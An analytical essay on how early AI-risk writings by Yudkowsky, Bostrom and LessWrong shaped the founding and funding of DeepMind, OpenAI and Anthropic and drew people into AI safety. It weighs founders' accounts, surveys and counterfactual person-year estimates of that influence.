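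Muehlhauser is well placed to know, since he has met many of these people through his grantmaking. The remark also ran slightly against his main point, that public argument is only a small part of the work needed. But he named nobody, gave no figure and did not say which writings he meant, so some of them may date from after 2015. "Influenced" could also cover both someone who changed careers because of *Superintelligence* and an official who already worked on export controls and found in the book a new reason to care about chips. His own career fits the first case, which may make such cases seem more common to him than they are.

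### Spreading a vocabulary

People can also use the ideas in the early writings without having read them. Matt Clifford, a British technology investor who helped prepare the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, said on a podcast that the kinds of risk people in China wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those in a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Staff at the Beijing Academy of AI talked about AI systems copying themselves without human help, and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford said he didn't know enough about the history to tell how much of the similarity was causal.

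Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, quoted Clifford in a 2025 appeal for donations as evidence that the forum reaches important decision-makers. His observation supports a more modest conclusion, because the academy's staff could have picked up the same terms in the many unofficial talks about AI safety that he said Chinese and foreign experts had held. Some of the terms are also much older than LessWrong. Armed forces and emergency services have long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, and anyone listing the ways a new technology could kill many people is likely to include them.

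Even if every term had come from LessWrong, this would be a different kind of success from recruitment. The academy's staff were already working on AI, and having the same list of risks as their foreign colleagues made those risks easier to discuss. Muehlhauser, by contrast, left his job and moved to another city to work on a problem he had learned about on a website.

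## Did the same writings bring in the people who founded and funded the laboratories?

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who became their first major investor. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start it. The clearest link to Anthropic is Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who learned about AI risk from the Singularity Institute and helped fund the company.

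The early writings can contribute to a laboratory by giving its founders an idea or by leading to an introduction or an investment. Introductions and investments can be traced through names and amounts, so the main doubt is whether someone else would have provided them. The only evidence that an idea came from the writings is often the founder's own account, given years later.

| Laboratory | Ideas | Introductions | Money |
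|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Shane Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000 and later ranked AI as the century's greatest risk | Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel | About $2.25 million from Thiel and his firm, later a small investment by Tallinn's fund |
| OpenAI (2015) | Altman and Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence* before they founded it | Indirect, through Thiel and DeepMind | Musk's early backing |
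| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei knew the argument by 2011 but doubted it | No clear case | Tallinn led an early funding round |

### DeepMind and the introduction to Thiel

Demis Hassabis was thinking about how to build intelligence before any of the early writings existed. In 1994, as a teenager at Cambridge, he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems, and decided that logic could not be the full answer, according to *Inside The Infinity Machine*, a UX Magazine podcast interview with his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" appeared in 1996.

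Legg had the older tie to Yudkowsky, having heard him speak in 2000. Yudkowsky may not have been worried about superintelligence by then, so the talk could as easily have made AGI sound achievable as risky. Legg went on to work with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, the model that later led Jan Leike to choose Hutter as his supervisor too. Legg completed his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute.

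In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. If someone built it badly, he said, the chance of human extinction within about a year was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg shared the Singularity Institute's worry about AI but not its confidence in theory, and he disagreed with it about what to do first. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that an abstract analysis of a human-level machine's safety would be very shaky because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how such a machine would work. One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from building it, since people could study the possible designs and check them for safety before building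 one.

According to a review of *The Infinity Machine* on the Millicosm blog, Legg and Hassabis went to America to raise money, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes the 2010 meeting between Hassabis and Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis noticed a chessboard in the living room. He had once been the second-best player in the world under 14, and he knew Thiel loved chess. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the reporters. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million).

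Few other investors would have done so. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an angel investor's blog post, reports that almost everyone Hassabis approached said no, and quotes his later remark that finding the first money "was very hard". This account fits the state of the field in 2010, when few people were interested in AI and DeepMind had no product, though stories about missed investments are often exaggerated in retelling. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's work, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in DeepMind, which he now thought too expensive and too mainstream.

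Without Thiel, Hassabis might have had to start DeepMind smaller or wait for other investors to become interested. But by 2013, when Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company, he could probably have found money elsewhere. DeepMind therefore depended on an unusual investor for only about two years.

Yudkowsky's introduction was easier to replace than Thiel's money. If Hassabis spent a year preparing, he had chosen his investor well before the party. Thiel already had links to the Singularity Institute's circle, and Legg knew people there, so someone else at the Summit might have introduced them. Even then, Hassabis would have relied on a conference the institute had built. The institute's network therefore deserves more credit than Yudkowsky's introduction.

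The sale to Google is better evidence that DeepMind's founders took the risks seriously than anything they said. Metz and colleagues report that the founders required that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered them a bigger payout but would not accept these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. They could, however, have arrived at these principles without Yudkowsky's help.

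### OpenAI: a lunch, a book and a post

Musk heard about the danger of superintelligent machines from Hassabis about two years before he recommended Bostrom's book. They met at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund, which had also invested in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis arranged a tour of SpaceX's headquarters, and over lunch Musk told him he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the colonists and destroy them there too. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he hadn't thought of that. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

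In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He was already worried about AI before the book, though it may have made him more so. Hassabis's introduction to Thiel probably mattered more than the book, since it led Hassabis to the conference where he met Musk.

Musk also had personal reasons for starting a laboratory. At his birthday party in July 2015, he argued about AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life. A few weeks later Musk attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, at SpaceX, though he no longer had a stake in DeepMind after Google bought it. Metz and colleagues attribute his part in founding OpenAI to his conviction that Page was wrong about AI and his anger at losing DeepMind. The anger did not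 come from a book, though a book can account for some of the conviction.

In February 2015, while running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Altman wrote on his blog that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had seen on the dangers of machine intelligence. He and Musk founded OpenAI with several researchers that December.

Eight years later, in February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman thought Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

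The post was at least partly a tease. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, and Altman was publicly telling him that he had helped bring it closer. That gave Altman a reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's influence. But Altman helped found OpenAI and knew why he had done it, and his remark about DeepMind agrees with accounts of how Hassabis met Thiel. He didn't explain how Yudkowsky had been critical to OpenAI's founding. He named no essay or conversation, and his own 2015 blog post recommended Bostrom.

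By some accounts, Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, belonged to a LessWrong reading group at Stripe, the payments company where he worked before. If so, he read the forum, but he may have joined the group because its subject already interested him. His membership alone wouldn't show why he left Stripe to work on AI.

OpenAI's founders also needed an unusual backer less than Hassabis did in 2010. In the autumn of 2012 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students published a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned their services, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. By 2015 a wealthy founder could see that AI was valuable without reading anything about its dangers. The early writings explain why OpenAI's founders talked so much about safety better than they explain why somebody founded another large laboratory.

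### Thiel's warning about the staff

Thiel later claimed that Yudkowsky had also won over OpenAI's employees. In *The Optimist*, the reporter Keach Hagey describes a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Thiel warned Altman about the influence of effective altruism and told him that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company", according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*.

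Thiel is an unreliable source on this subject. He once funded Yudkowsky but came to oppose his ideas fiercely, and that hostility could easily lead him to exaggerate Yudkowsky's influence. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel thinks the Antichrist is someone like this AI doomer* reports on recordings of Thiel's closed-door lectures in September 2025, in which he said that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]".

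Thiel's figure is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, in which only 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing as a top influence, even though many of the respondents worked on AI safety. OpenAI also employed engineers and sales staff who did not work on safety. People can believe an argument without counting it among the main influences on their careers, so the share of believers could have been well above 11 per cent. Half of the company still seems too many, and Thiel probably did not mean it as an estimate.

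The board then removed Altman, but took him back within five days because so many employees threatened to leave with him. This does not necessarily mean that fewer than half of them believed that OpenAI was rushing towards disaster. Employees could have agreed with Yudkowsky about AI and still wanted Altman back, because the directors may not have acted out of concern for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, calls the safety explanation a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies and by people who dislike anyone worried about AI. Mowshowitz has long written for LessWrong and so has a side in the dispute, but Metz and colleagues also report that the directors had stopped trusting Altman.

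### Anthropic and what Amodei thought in 2011

About 15 engineers and scientists, led by Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. He thought a deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial, and he and other researchers had tried and failed to persuade the board to push Altman out. Metz and colleagues mention Amodei's ties to effective altruism and describe Anthropic as an attempt to build AI with the tight controls that effective altruists wanted. This suggests that the ideas in the early writings reached Anthropic mainly through effective altruism, which had taken many of its views on AI from those writings.

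Amodei had known the argument for at least ten years by then. On 10 May 2011 he joined a phone call between Holden Karnofsky, who was deciding what to tell donors about the Singularity Institute, and Tallinn, who supported it. Karnofsky and Tallinn both edited the paraphrased transcript, which is followed by six weeks of their emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei accepted that people might want to be cautious about dangerous possibilities, but he doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different than expected, and the actions meant to defuse it might set it off. He thought the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI was so vague that it most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. He also suggested that Google or Facebook might soon make discoveries that changed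 everyone's ideas about intelligent systems.

Researchers at such companies did change the field within a few years, so the doubt was well founded. It also shows that someone could hear the early argument from a committed supporter, reject much of it, and later found a company devoted to AI safety. The institute may have led Amodei to think about the question without supplying his answer. His remarks receive no grade because he was not describing how he entered the field, and they don't show what his co-founders had read.

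### Jaan Tallinn: from reader to funder

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create the calling service Skype, explained himself much more clearly on the same call. He said the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone, and in a later email he gave the same odds that someone would build AGI within 20 years. He admitted that he knew little about the institute's research. He thought the institute's most important contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem.

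His emails show how thoroughly he had absorbed the early writings. He sent Karnofsky a link to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay from the Sequences. He also used a classification from the book Bostrom was then writing, which distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world.

Tallinn also made arguments of his own. When Karnofsky brought up his idea of an AGI that worked like Google Maps, Tallinn replied that someone could easily connect it to a second, very simple program with a goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. The program would repeatedly query the AGI about which data to send over the internet to advance that goal, and then send whatever the AGI recommended. Together they would act on the world even though the AGI only answered questions.

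Tallinn then argued that Karnofsky could be right only if the first AGI was of the Google Maps kind, worked without harmful side effects, and couldn't be used to make a more dangerous one. He put the chance of all three being true at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent once he considered other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

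Tallinn's account deserves the top grade because he learned of the problem from the institute and was still using its arguments to explain his concern. He had a reason to praise the institute, since he was defending it to someone who advised donors, but he had no obvious reason to invent where he first heard of the problem. He also volunteered that he didn't know the institute's research well.

He also told Karnofsky that he knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups and that the world needed many more, "be they commercial or not". This helps to explain why he invested in companies that were trying to build AGI even though he feared it.

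Tallinn's investment fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, so his money came too late to decide whether the company got started. He has corrected people who name him beside Thiel as one of its original backers. The fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind, which would have been worth roughly $6.5 million at Google's price of $650 million.

Tallinn had a larger role at Anthropic, where he led the first big funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Amazon and Google later invested $6 billion between them, but only after the company had a record. Another investor might well have led the first round, since Amodei had already shown with GPT-3 what his team could do. But an investor with no interest in safety might have pressed the founders harder for early products, so Tallinn's money may have affected what kind of company they could build, even if they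 could have raised the same sum elsewhere.

### Four companies out of five

Lightcone Infrastructure made the broadest claim about the laboratories' leaders, writing in its 2024 appeal for donations that the leadership of at least four of five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI, which Musk founded in 2023) had "clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". Lightcone repeated the claim a year later, when it needed about $2 million to keep going and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away much of Tallinn's money, offered to add up to $325,000 to what other donors gave.

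An organisation in that position has a strong incentive to overstate its influence. Elsewhere in the same appeal it claims specific shares of the credit, such as 30 per cent for *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, and 7 per cent for a bestselling book by MIRI. The phrase "heavily influenced" is much harder to check than those figures.

Meta looks like the exception, since Zuckerberg's refusal to accept DeepMind's conditions suggests that the argument for special safeguards had not much persuaded him at the time. Each of the other four has some link to the early writings, but few of the links involve LessWrong. Legg heard Yudkowsky speak nine years before the forum opened, and had finished his doctorate by the time it did. Musk heard the argument from Hassabis and then praised a book by Bostrom. Amodei discussed the Singularity Institute's ideas in 2011 and thought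 they probably wouldn't apply. Altman's post comes closest to confirming the claim, but it credited Yudkowsky personally and didn't mention LessWrong.

Four out of five is therefore a fair count if "ideas from LessWrong" means the argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom shared, and if a leader who heard it and doubted it still counts as influenced. The count is too high if the phrase means that the forum itself changed what these people did. Altman wrote the post that best supports the claim, and in it he thanked Yudkowsky for speeding up a technology that Yudkowsky wanted to stop. On either reading, then, the claim doesn't show that LessWrong improved these leaders' decisions.

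## Would these people have come anyway?

Many of the people who credit the early writings would probably have reached AI safety without them, though some would have arrived years later. Nobody has measured how many, or how much later. When people explain how they entered the field, they describe what they remember as important. But the effect of a text also depends on what they would have done if they had never read it, which they can only guess.

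### Why naming a book doesn't settle it

People reconstruct their motives years after a decision, when they know how it turned out and which explanations their colleagues find natural. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, gave two accounts of his own history in 2023. In mid-2023, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. That August, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that until the previous winter he had thought existential risk would matter only in a distant future, and had been "somehow looking the other way". Both accounts can be true, since someone can be mildly interested in a topic and do nothing about it. But a researcher who read only the FAQ might date his concern to about 2013, while one who read only the essay would date it to 2023.

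A small inquiry from 2022 had a related difficulty. A data scientist in Finland, who organised effective altruism events but was undecided about AI risk, asked other students on an online safety course what had convinced them. She was looking for people who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in safety, and three of those who replied had done so. They had first heard of the subject from various sources, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence.

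After she published this, another student who remembered answering her objected that they had not mentioned the book, though they had read it and thought well of it. She explained that this student was not one of the three, because they had come to safety before machine learning. Her count was therefore correct. But she added that she could have counted four if she had known about the student's academic work in AI and good opinion of the book, unless the book had not really influenced them. It is easy to assume in this way that a book someone liked also changed their career.

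Some respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had read *Superintelligence* and separately found the 80,000 Hours website at around the same time. Others did not remember or did not say which of several sources came first. Eli Rose thought that many more people had probably found two sets of ideas independently than said so, because the survey had not asked. If either source alone would have been enough to bring such a person into AI safety, they would still have come without the other, however sincerely they praise it.

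People already inclined towards the subject also go looking for it. The Finnish data scientist asked her friends what they had read before they became convinced. The most common answer was that they had always known AI was important, which was why they started reading. She herself took AI risk less seriously after finishing *Superintelligence*, partly because of a passage about AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. Another reader replied that the book had introduced them to the subject and that they had accepted its arguments almost at once. Since both read the same book, the difference must lie in the readers or their circumstances.

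However, an inclination can be very general. Without Yudkowsky, Nate Soares would very likely have kept trying to save the world by redesigning government and might never have thought of doing it through AI.

### Removing one text or all of them

The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing a single text or all the early writings. If a student in 2021 had never opened *Superintelligence*, a friend, a university group or an online course could have made the same argument to her. If neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had written anything, some of those sources might not have been discussing AI, since effective altruism took many of its views on AI from them. The early writings could therefore have had a large effect as a whole even if most recruits could have joined the field without the particular text they name.

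Rose faced a version of this problem when he credited a first contact to HPMOR rather than to the friend who had mentioned it. He explained in a footnote that anyone could have done what the friend did, but "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". He then conceded that this distinction might be inconsistent, because the rest of his count ignored whether an influence was replaceable.

### What else could have drawn them

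Other warnings and events could have brought the same people in, but several of these had links of their own to the early writings.

| Other cause | Date | Link to the early writings |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings by Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good | 1960 and 1965 | They came first, though Luke Muehlhauser found Good's on LessWrong |
| Stuart Russell's advocacy | From about 2013 | He had his own interest in the question and later used Bostrom's arguments |
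| AlphaGo's victory at Go | 2016 | Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | 2016 | Two of its authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, already knew the Singularity Institute's case |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | Sam Altman credits Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI |

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion. Together they had made much of the later argument, yet almost nobody worked on the problem for the next 35 years. Their warnings evidently drew in far fewer people than the later combination of regular new essays and a forum where readers could find one another.

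Russell is the most plausible independent source. He told GiveWell that he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away with the impression that most AI researchers did not want to discuss the long-term effects of major advances (*A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, he became preoccupied with the question "What if we succeed?" about ten years before the profile, and he began campaigning against autonomous weapons after Human Rights Watch emailed him in 2013.

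By February 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out, Russell was also using an argument from Bostrom's earlier work. He said that programmers might fail to specify an acceptable goal for a machine, and that training it with rewards would not solve this, because someone must still define when it earns the reward. Bostrom's "paperclip argument", about a machine that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense, applied to both approaches. Russell suggested that GiveWell talk to Bostrom. Given his workshop, Russell would probably have spoken out anyway, but he might have had fewer arguments to make and fewer people making them with him.

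Russell could also reach readers whom Bostrom put off. A Finnish algorithms researcher read both *Superintelligence* and Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, on the data scientist's recommendation. He found Bostrom's book "a bit nuts" but said Russell was "clearly not a madman". He still decided the whole subject was too weird and stayed out of it.

Progress in AI was also changing minds. A few years before the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California ended in scepticism about whether the long-term risks were worth discussing. In Puerto Rico, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom attributes the change largely to the success of deep learning in between. Russell told the magazine that nearly all the colleagues he spoke to had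 seen unexpected progress. But *Superintelligence* also came out between the two meetings, so comparing them can't separate the book's effect from the technology's.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated part of the worry as ordinary machine-learning problems, such as a system that finds an unintended way to earn its reward. Researchers could take up AI safety through these problems without believing in superintelligence. But when the Finnish data scientist came across the paper, after a friend advised her to read Christiano, she thought it listed good practices that industry would adopt anyway and saw no reason to change her work.

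A speaker on The Last Invention, a podcast about AI, makes the much stronger claim that ChatGPT and the whole worry about AI risk descend from the Extropians. The early writings did help to launch companies, but the technology had other origins. Bengio traces the transformer, the network design that language models use, to his group's academic work on attention, which lets a network select the relevant parts of its input. At the time, he was thinking about how intelligence works and had no interest in Bostrom's questions. Someone would probably have built a system like ChatGPT without the early writings, though perhaps later.

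### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are a useful test because they knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, became prominent voices on AI risk in 2023, and do not credit Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Hinton could have been persuaded much earlier. He met Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London in 2015 and told him that he did not expect AI to arrive before 2070. According to The New Yorker, Hinton also said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", meaning that he thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Asked whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

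So Hinton already accepted an important part of Bostrom's case but lacked a reason to hurry. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded when he received the physics prize, he said that he regretted not worrying sooner and that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off. At the time of the interview, he gave even odds that AI would surpass people within 4 to 19 years. He cited Alan Turing's writing from the 1950s as an early warning.

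In *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, Hinton said that ChatGPT had alerted the general public, but that he had changed his own view when he realised digital intelligence has a great advantage over biological intelligence. Bengio sets out the reasoning, which he takes from a talk Hinton gave in May 2023. People share what they learn through speech, at about 39 bits a second, while computers can share it many orders of magnitude faster. A network that only matched human principles of intelligence would therefore soon outdo people. In the interview, Hinton admitted that others had recognised the danger 20 years earlier. He mentioned Yudkowsky only as someone too certain of disaster.

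A book played a larger part in Bengio's change of mind, though it was published after 2015. He read *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its argument "intellectually", but still believed that AI research was on a good path and that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures, but he grew increasingly impressed over the next month or two. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had been trying to give neural networks. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He read more about safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

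Bengio's accounts of his change of mind differ in emphasis. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, which is quicker than the gradual change he describes in his essay. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but did not take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. In all three accounts the change came after ChatGPT, so its date is more reliable than any single explanation of it.

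Visible progress in AI brought these two men to AI safety after hearing the argument had not been enough. This is good evidence that some people would have come without the early writings, but weaker evidence that the writings were unnecessary even for them. Russell had used Bostrom's reasoning before he wrote the book that Bengio read, and people brought in by the early writings had produced part of the safety literature that Bengio turned to in 2023.

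Hinton and Bengio were also not typical recruits. Each had spent decades on the technology, and Bengio describes how painful it was to question the value of his own work. The median respondent to the 2020 survey first encountered these ideas at age 20, when they had much less to give up. Younger people might have responded sooner to a weaker prompt, such as AlphaGo.

### Never, or only later

Counting years of work is a way to combine the people who would never have come with those who would have come late. Take 100 people who joined because of the early writings, and suppose that all of them start at once and stay for ten years. Together they supply 1,000 person-years. The early writings deserve credit only for the years that would otherwise have been missing:

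added person-years = (people who would never have come × 10) + (people who would have come late × years of delay)

Suppose 100 people entered AI safety after reading these writings, and each worked in it for ten years. If 30 of them would never have come without the writings and the other 70 would have come four years later, the writings added 30 × 10 + 70 × 4 = 580 person-years, or 58 per cent of the total. If only 5 would never have come and the other 95 would have come one year later, the writings added 5 × 10 + 95 × 1 = 145 person-years, or 14.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but neither set is absurd, and all 100 people could give the same accounts of how they entered the field in both cases.

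The result also depends on how many years are counted. Over 20 years, the same assumptions give 880 of 2,000 person-years in the first case (44 per cent) and 195 of 2,000 in the second (just under 10 per cent). The field loses a fixed number of years when someone arrives late, but the loss keeps growing if they never come. Over only ten years, a person who would have come ten years late counts the same as one who would never have come. Soares agreed with MIRI by July 2013. If he would otherwise have waited for ChatGPT, as Bengio did, his delay would have been more than nine years.

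The higher figure seems more realistic for people who joined around 2011. Russell was not yet campaigning, AlphaGo and "Concrete Problems" were five years away, and few of the programmes that later recruited people existed. For many of them, four years would have been a short delay. For someone who joined in 2021, when university groups and courses were presenting the same arguments, a delay of about a year is easy to believe. But that lower figure is for the loss of a single text. If none of the early writings had existed, some of the groups and courses would not have existed either, and the delay would have been longer.

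The calculation also ignores how recruits affected one another. Money was scarce in the early years, so a person hired by MIRI may have taken a post that another candidate would have filled, in which case the field gained less than one extra worker. But Muehlhauser and Jaan Tallinn later funded other people's work, and some of those people might have joined later if the two of them had.

### What would narrow the range

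Documents from the time are better evidence than recollections. Job applications, emails and old forum posts could show what a person was planning before they read the text, as Holden Karnofsky's posts from 2010 and 2012 do for him. An interviewer could ask what else the person was reading, what job they would have taken instead, and whether they had gone looking for the subject. It would help to ask these questions before mentioning any book.

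A comparison group would help more. Researchers could take students who finished similar degrees between 2010 and 2015 and compare how many readers and non-readers of the early writings worked on safety by 2016, 2020 and 2024. The non-readers would provide an estimate of how many people come to the field anyway, and how late. The comparison would still be imperfect because students chose whether to read the writings. Researchers might partly avoid this problem by using the dates when *Superintelligence* came out in different languages, since students don't control when a translation is published.

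A giveaway by lottery would be the cleanest test, but it would have to be large. If 1 per cent of mathematics olympiad contestants would end up in AI safety anyway, and a copy of HPMOR doubled that, about 13 of the 650 contestants in the Russian group's plan would join, compared with 6 or 7 in an equal group without the book. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the organisers would need to run several such giveaways and wait about ten years for the results.

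### Why an early year may count for more

The calculation counts a person-year in 2012 the same as one in 2025, though they may have had very different effects. One more worker adds 2 per cent to a field of 50 people but only 0.1 per cent to a field of 1,000. Early arrivals also set up institutions and posed problems that later ones could take up. For example, Bengio's present research aims to build an AI that explains the world without having goals of its own. His description of how to make it honest starts from a problem that Christiano and colleagues had set out, which is how to get a system to report what it knows instead of what a person would say. Christiano has not said what first interested him in safety, so we can't simply credit the early writings. But Bengio could start further along in 2023 because other people had already begun the work.

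Starting early also has disadvantages. Some of the first recruits spent years on theorems for a kind of machine that nobody went on to build. Bengio arrived late, but with a reputation that no newcomer in 2011 could have matched. He now leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for policymakers, which 30 countries agreed to set up in 2023.

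## Was recruitment worth more than the technical content?

Yudkowsky's best-known writing probably added more work on AI safety through the people it recruited than he could have done himself in the same years. Most people who wrote about AI risk could not have expected this, because few writers attract any recruits. By 2014, before anyone could know how the early research would turn out, some effective altruists were arguing that early effort should go into recruiting. MIRI's leaders have since given up on much of that early research, though some of the ideas behind it are still in use.

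### The argument for recruiting first

In *The haste consideration*, a post for 80,000 Hours, Matt Wage (2012) asked readers to compare two lives. In the first, you do nothing for others for two years, then spend the rest of your career doing as much good as you can. In the second, you spend those two years persuading one person to take up such a career, and do nothing more yourself. Wage assumed that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic and is at least as effective at doing good as you are. The second life then does at least as much good, because the recruit does everything you would have done in the first. Wage concluded that the next two years could plausibly matter more than the rest of a career.

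This follows almost by definition once the recruit exists. The argument therefore depends on Wage's guess that most people could find such a recruit in under two years, and he gave no evidence for it.

Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* argues that recruiting early may only bring a movement to its full size a few years sooner, because growth slows once the movement has reached most of the people likely to join. Nine years after Wage's post, *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* argued that this had happened to effective altruism, which had grown by more than 50 per cent a year around 2010 but by only about 10 per cent a year from 2018 to 2020. It also reported that its writer found close friends much easier to recruit than anyone else, and advised some students to spend as little as one month in total on recruiting.

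AI safety has not followed that pattern so far. The field grew many times over between 2017 and 2025, so it was still far from its full size when the critic was writing. Early recruitment is also worth more if advanced AI arrives while the field is still growing, because the field will then be larger than it would otherwise have been at the time that matters most.

Toby Ord, then at FHI, reached a conclusion similar to Wage's in his 2014 essay "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk". His main reason for delaying research was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

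Other kinds of work are better done early. A movement heading the wrong way gains more from changing course sooner. People who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruits can bring in more recruits, and Ord thought that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. People, money and influence can also be redirected, so they keep much of their value even if the first idea of the problem was wrong.

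Ord guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction might have ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to the same hour of later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would have been worth more than a hundred hours of research that year. But he offered these numbers only as plausible, without data. He also assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which left recruits plenty of time to become useful.

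Ord saw one reason to start some research early. Some projects have stages that people must complete in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Muehlhauser's story about the security expert Bruce relies on the same idea. Ord was less sure of this consideration than of any other, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

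### Owen Cotton-Barratt's case for some early research

Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to Ord, his colleague at FHI, that nobody knew when the danger would come. If it came early, few people would have worked on it by then, so each extra person would make a bigger difference. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with safety work for human-level AI arriving in the five or so decades after that ("later").

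He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort people put into it. An extra unit of work is then worth 1/x, where x is the total effort the problem will ever receive. In his first model, present work has no effect on how much others do later:

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total effort if AI comes later ÷ total effort if it comes soon)

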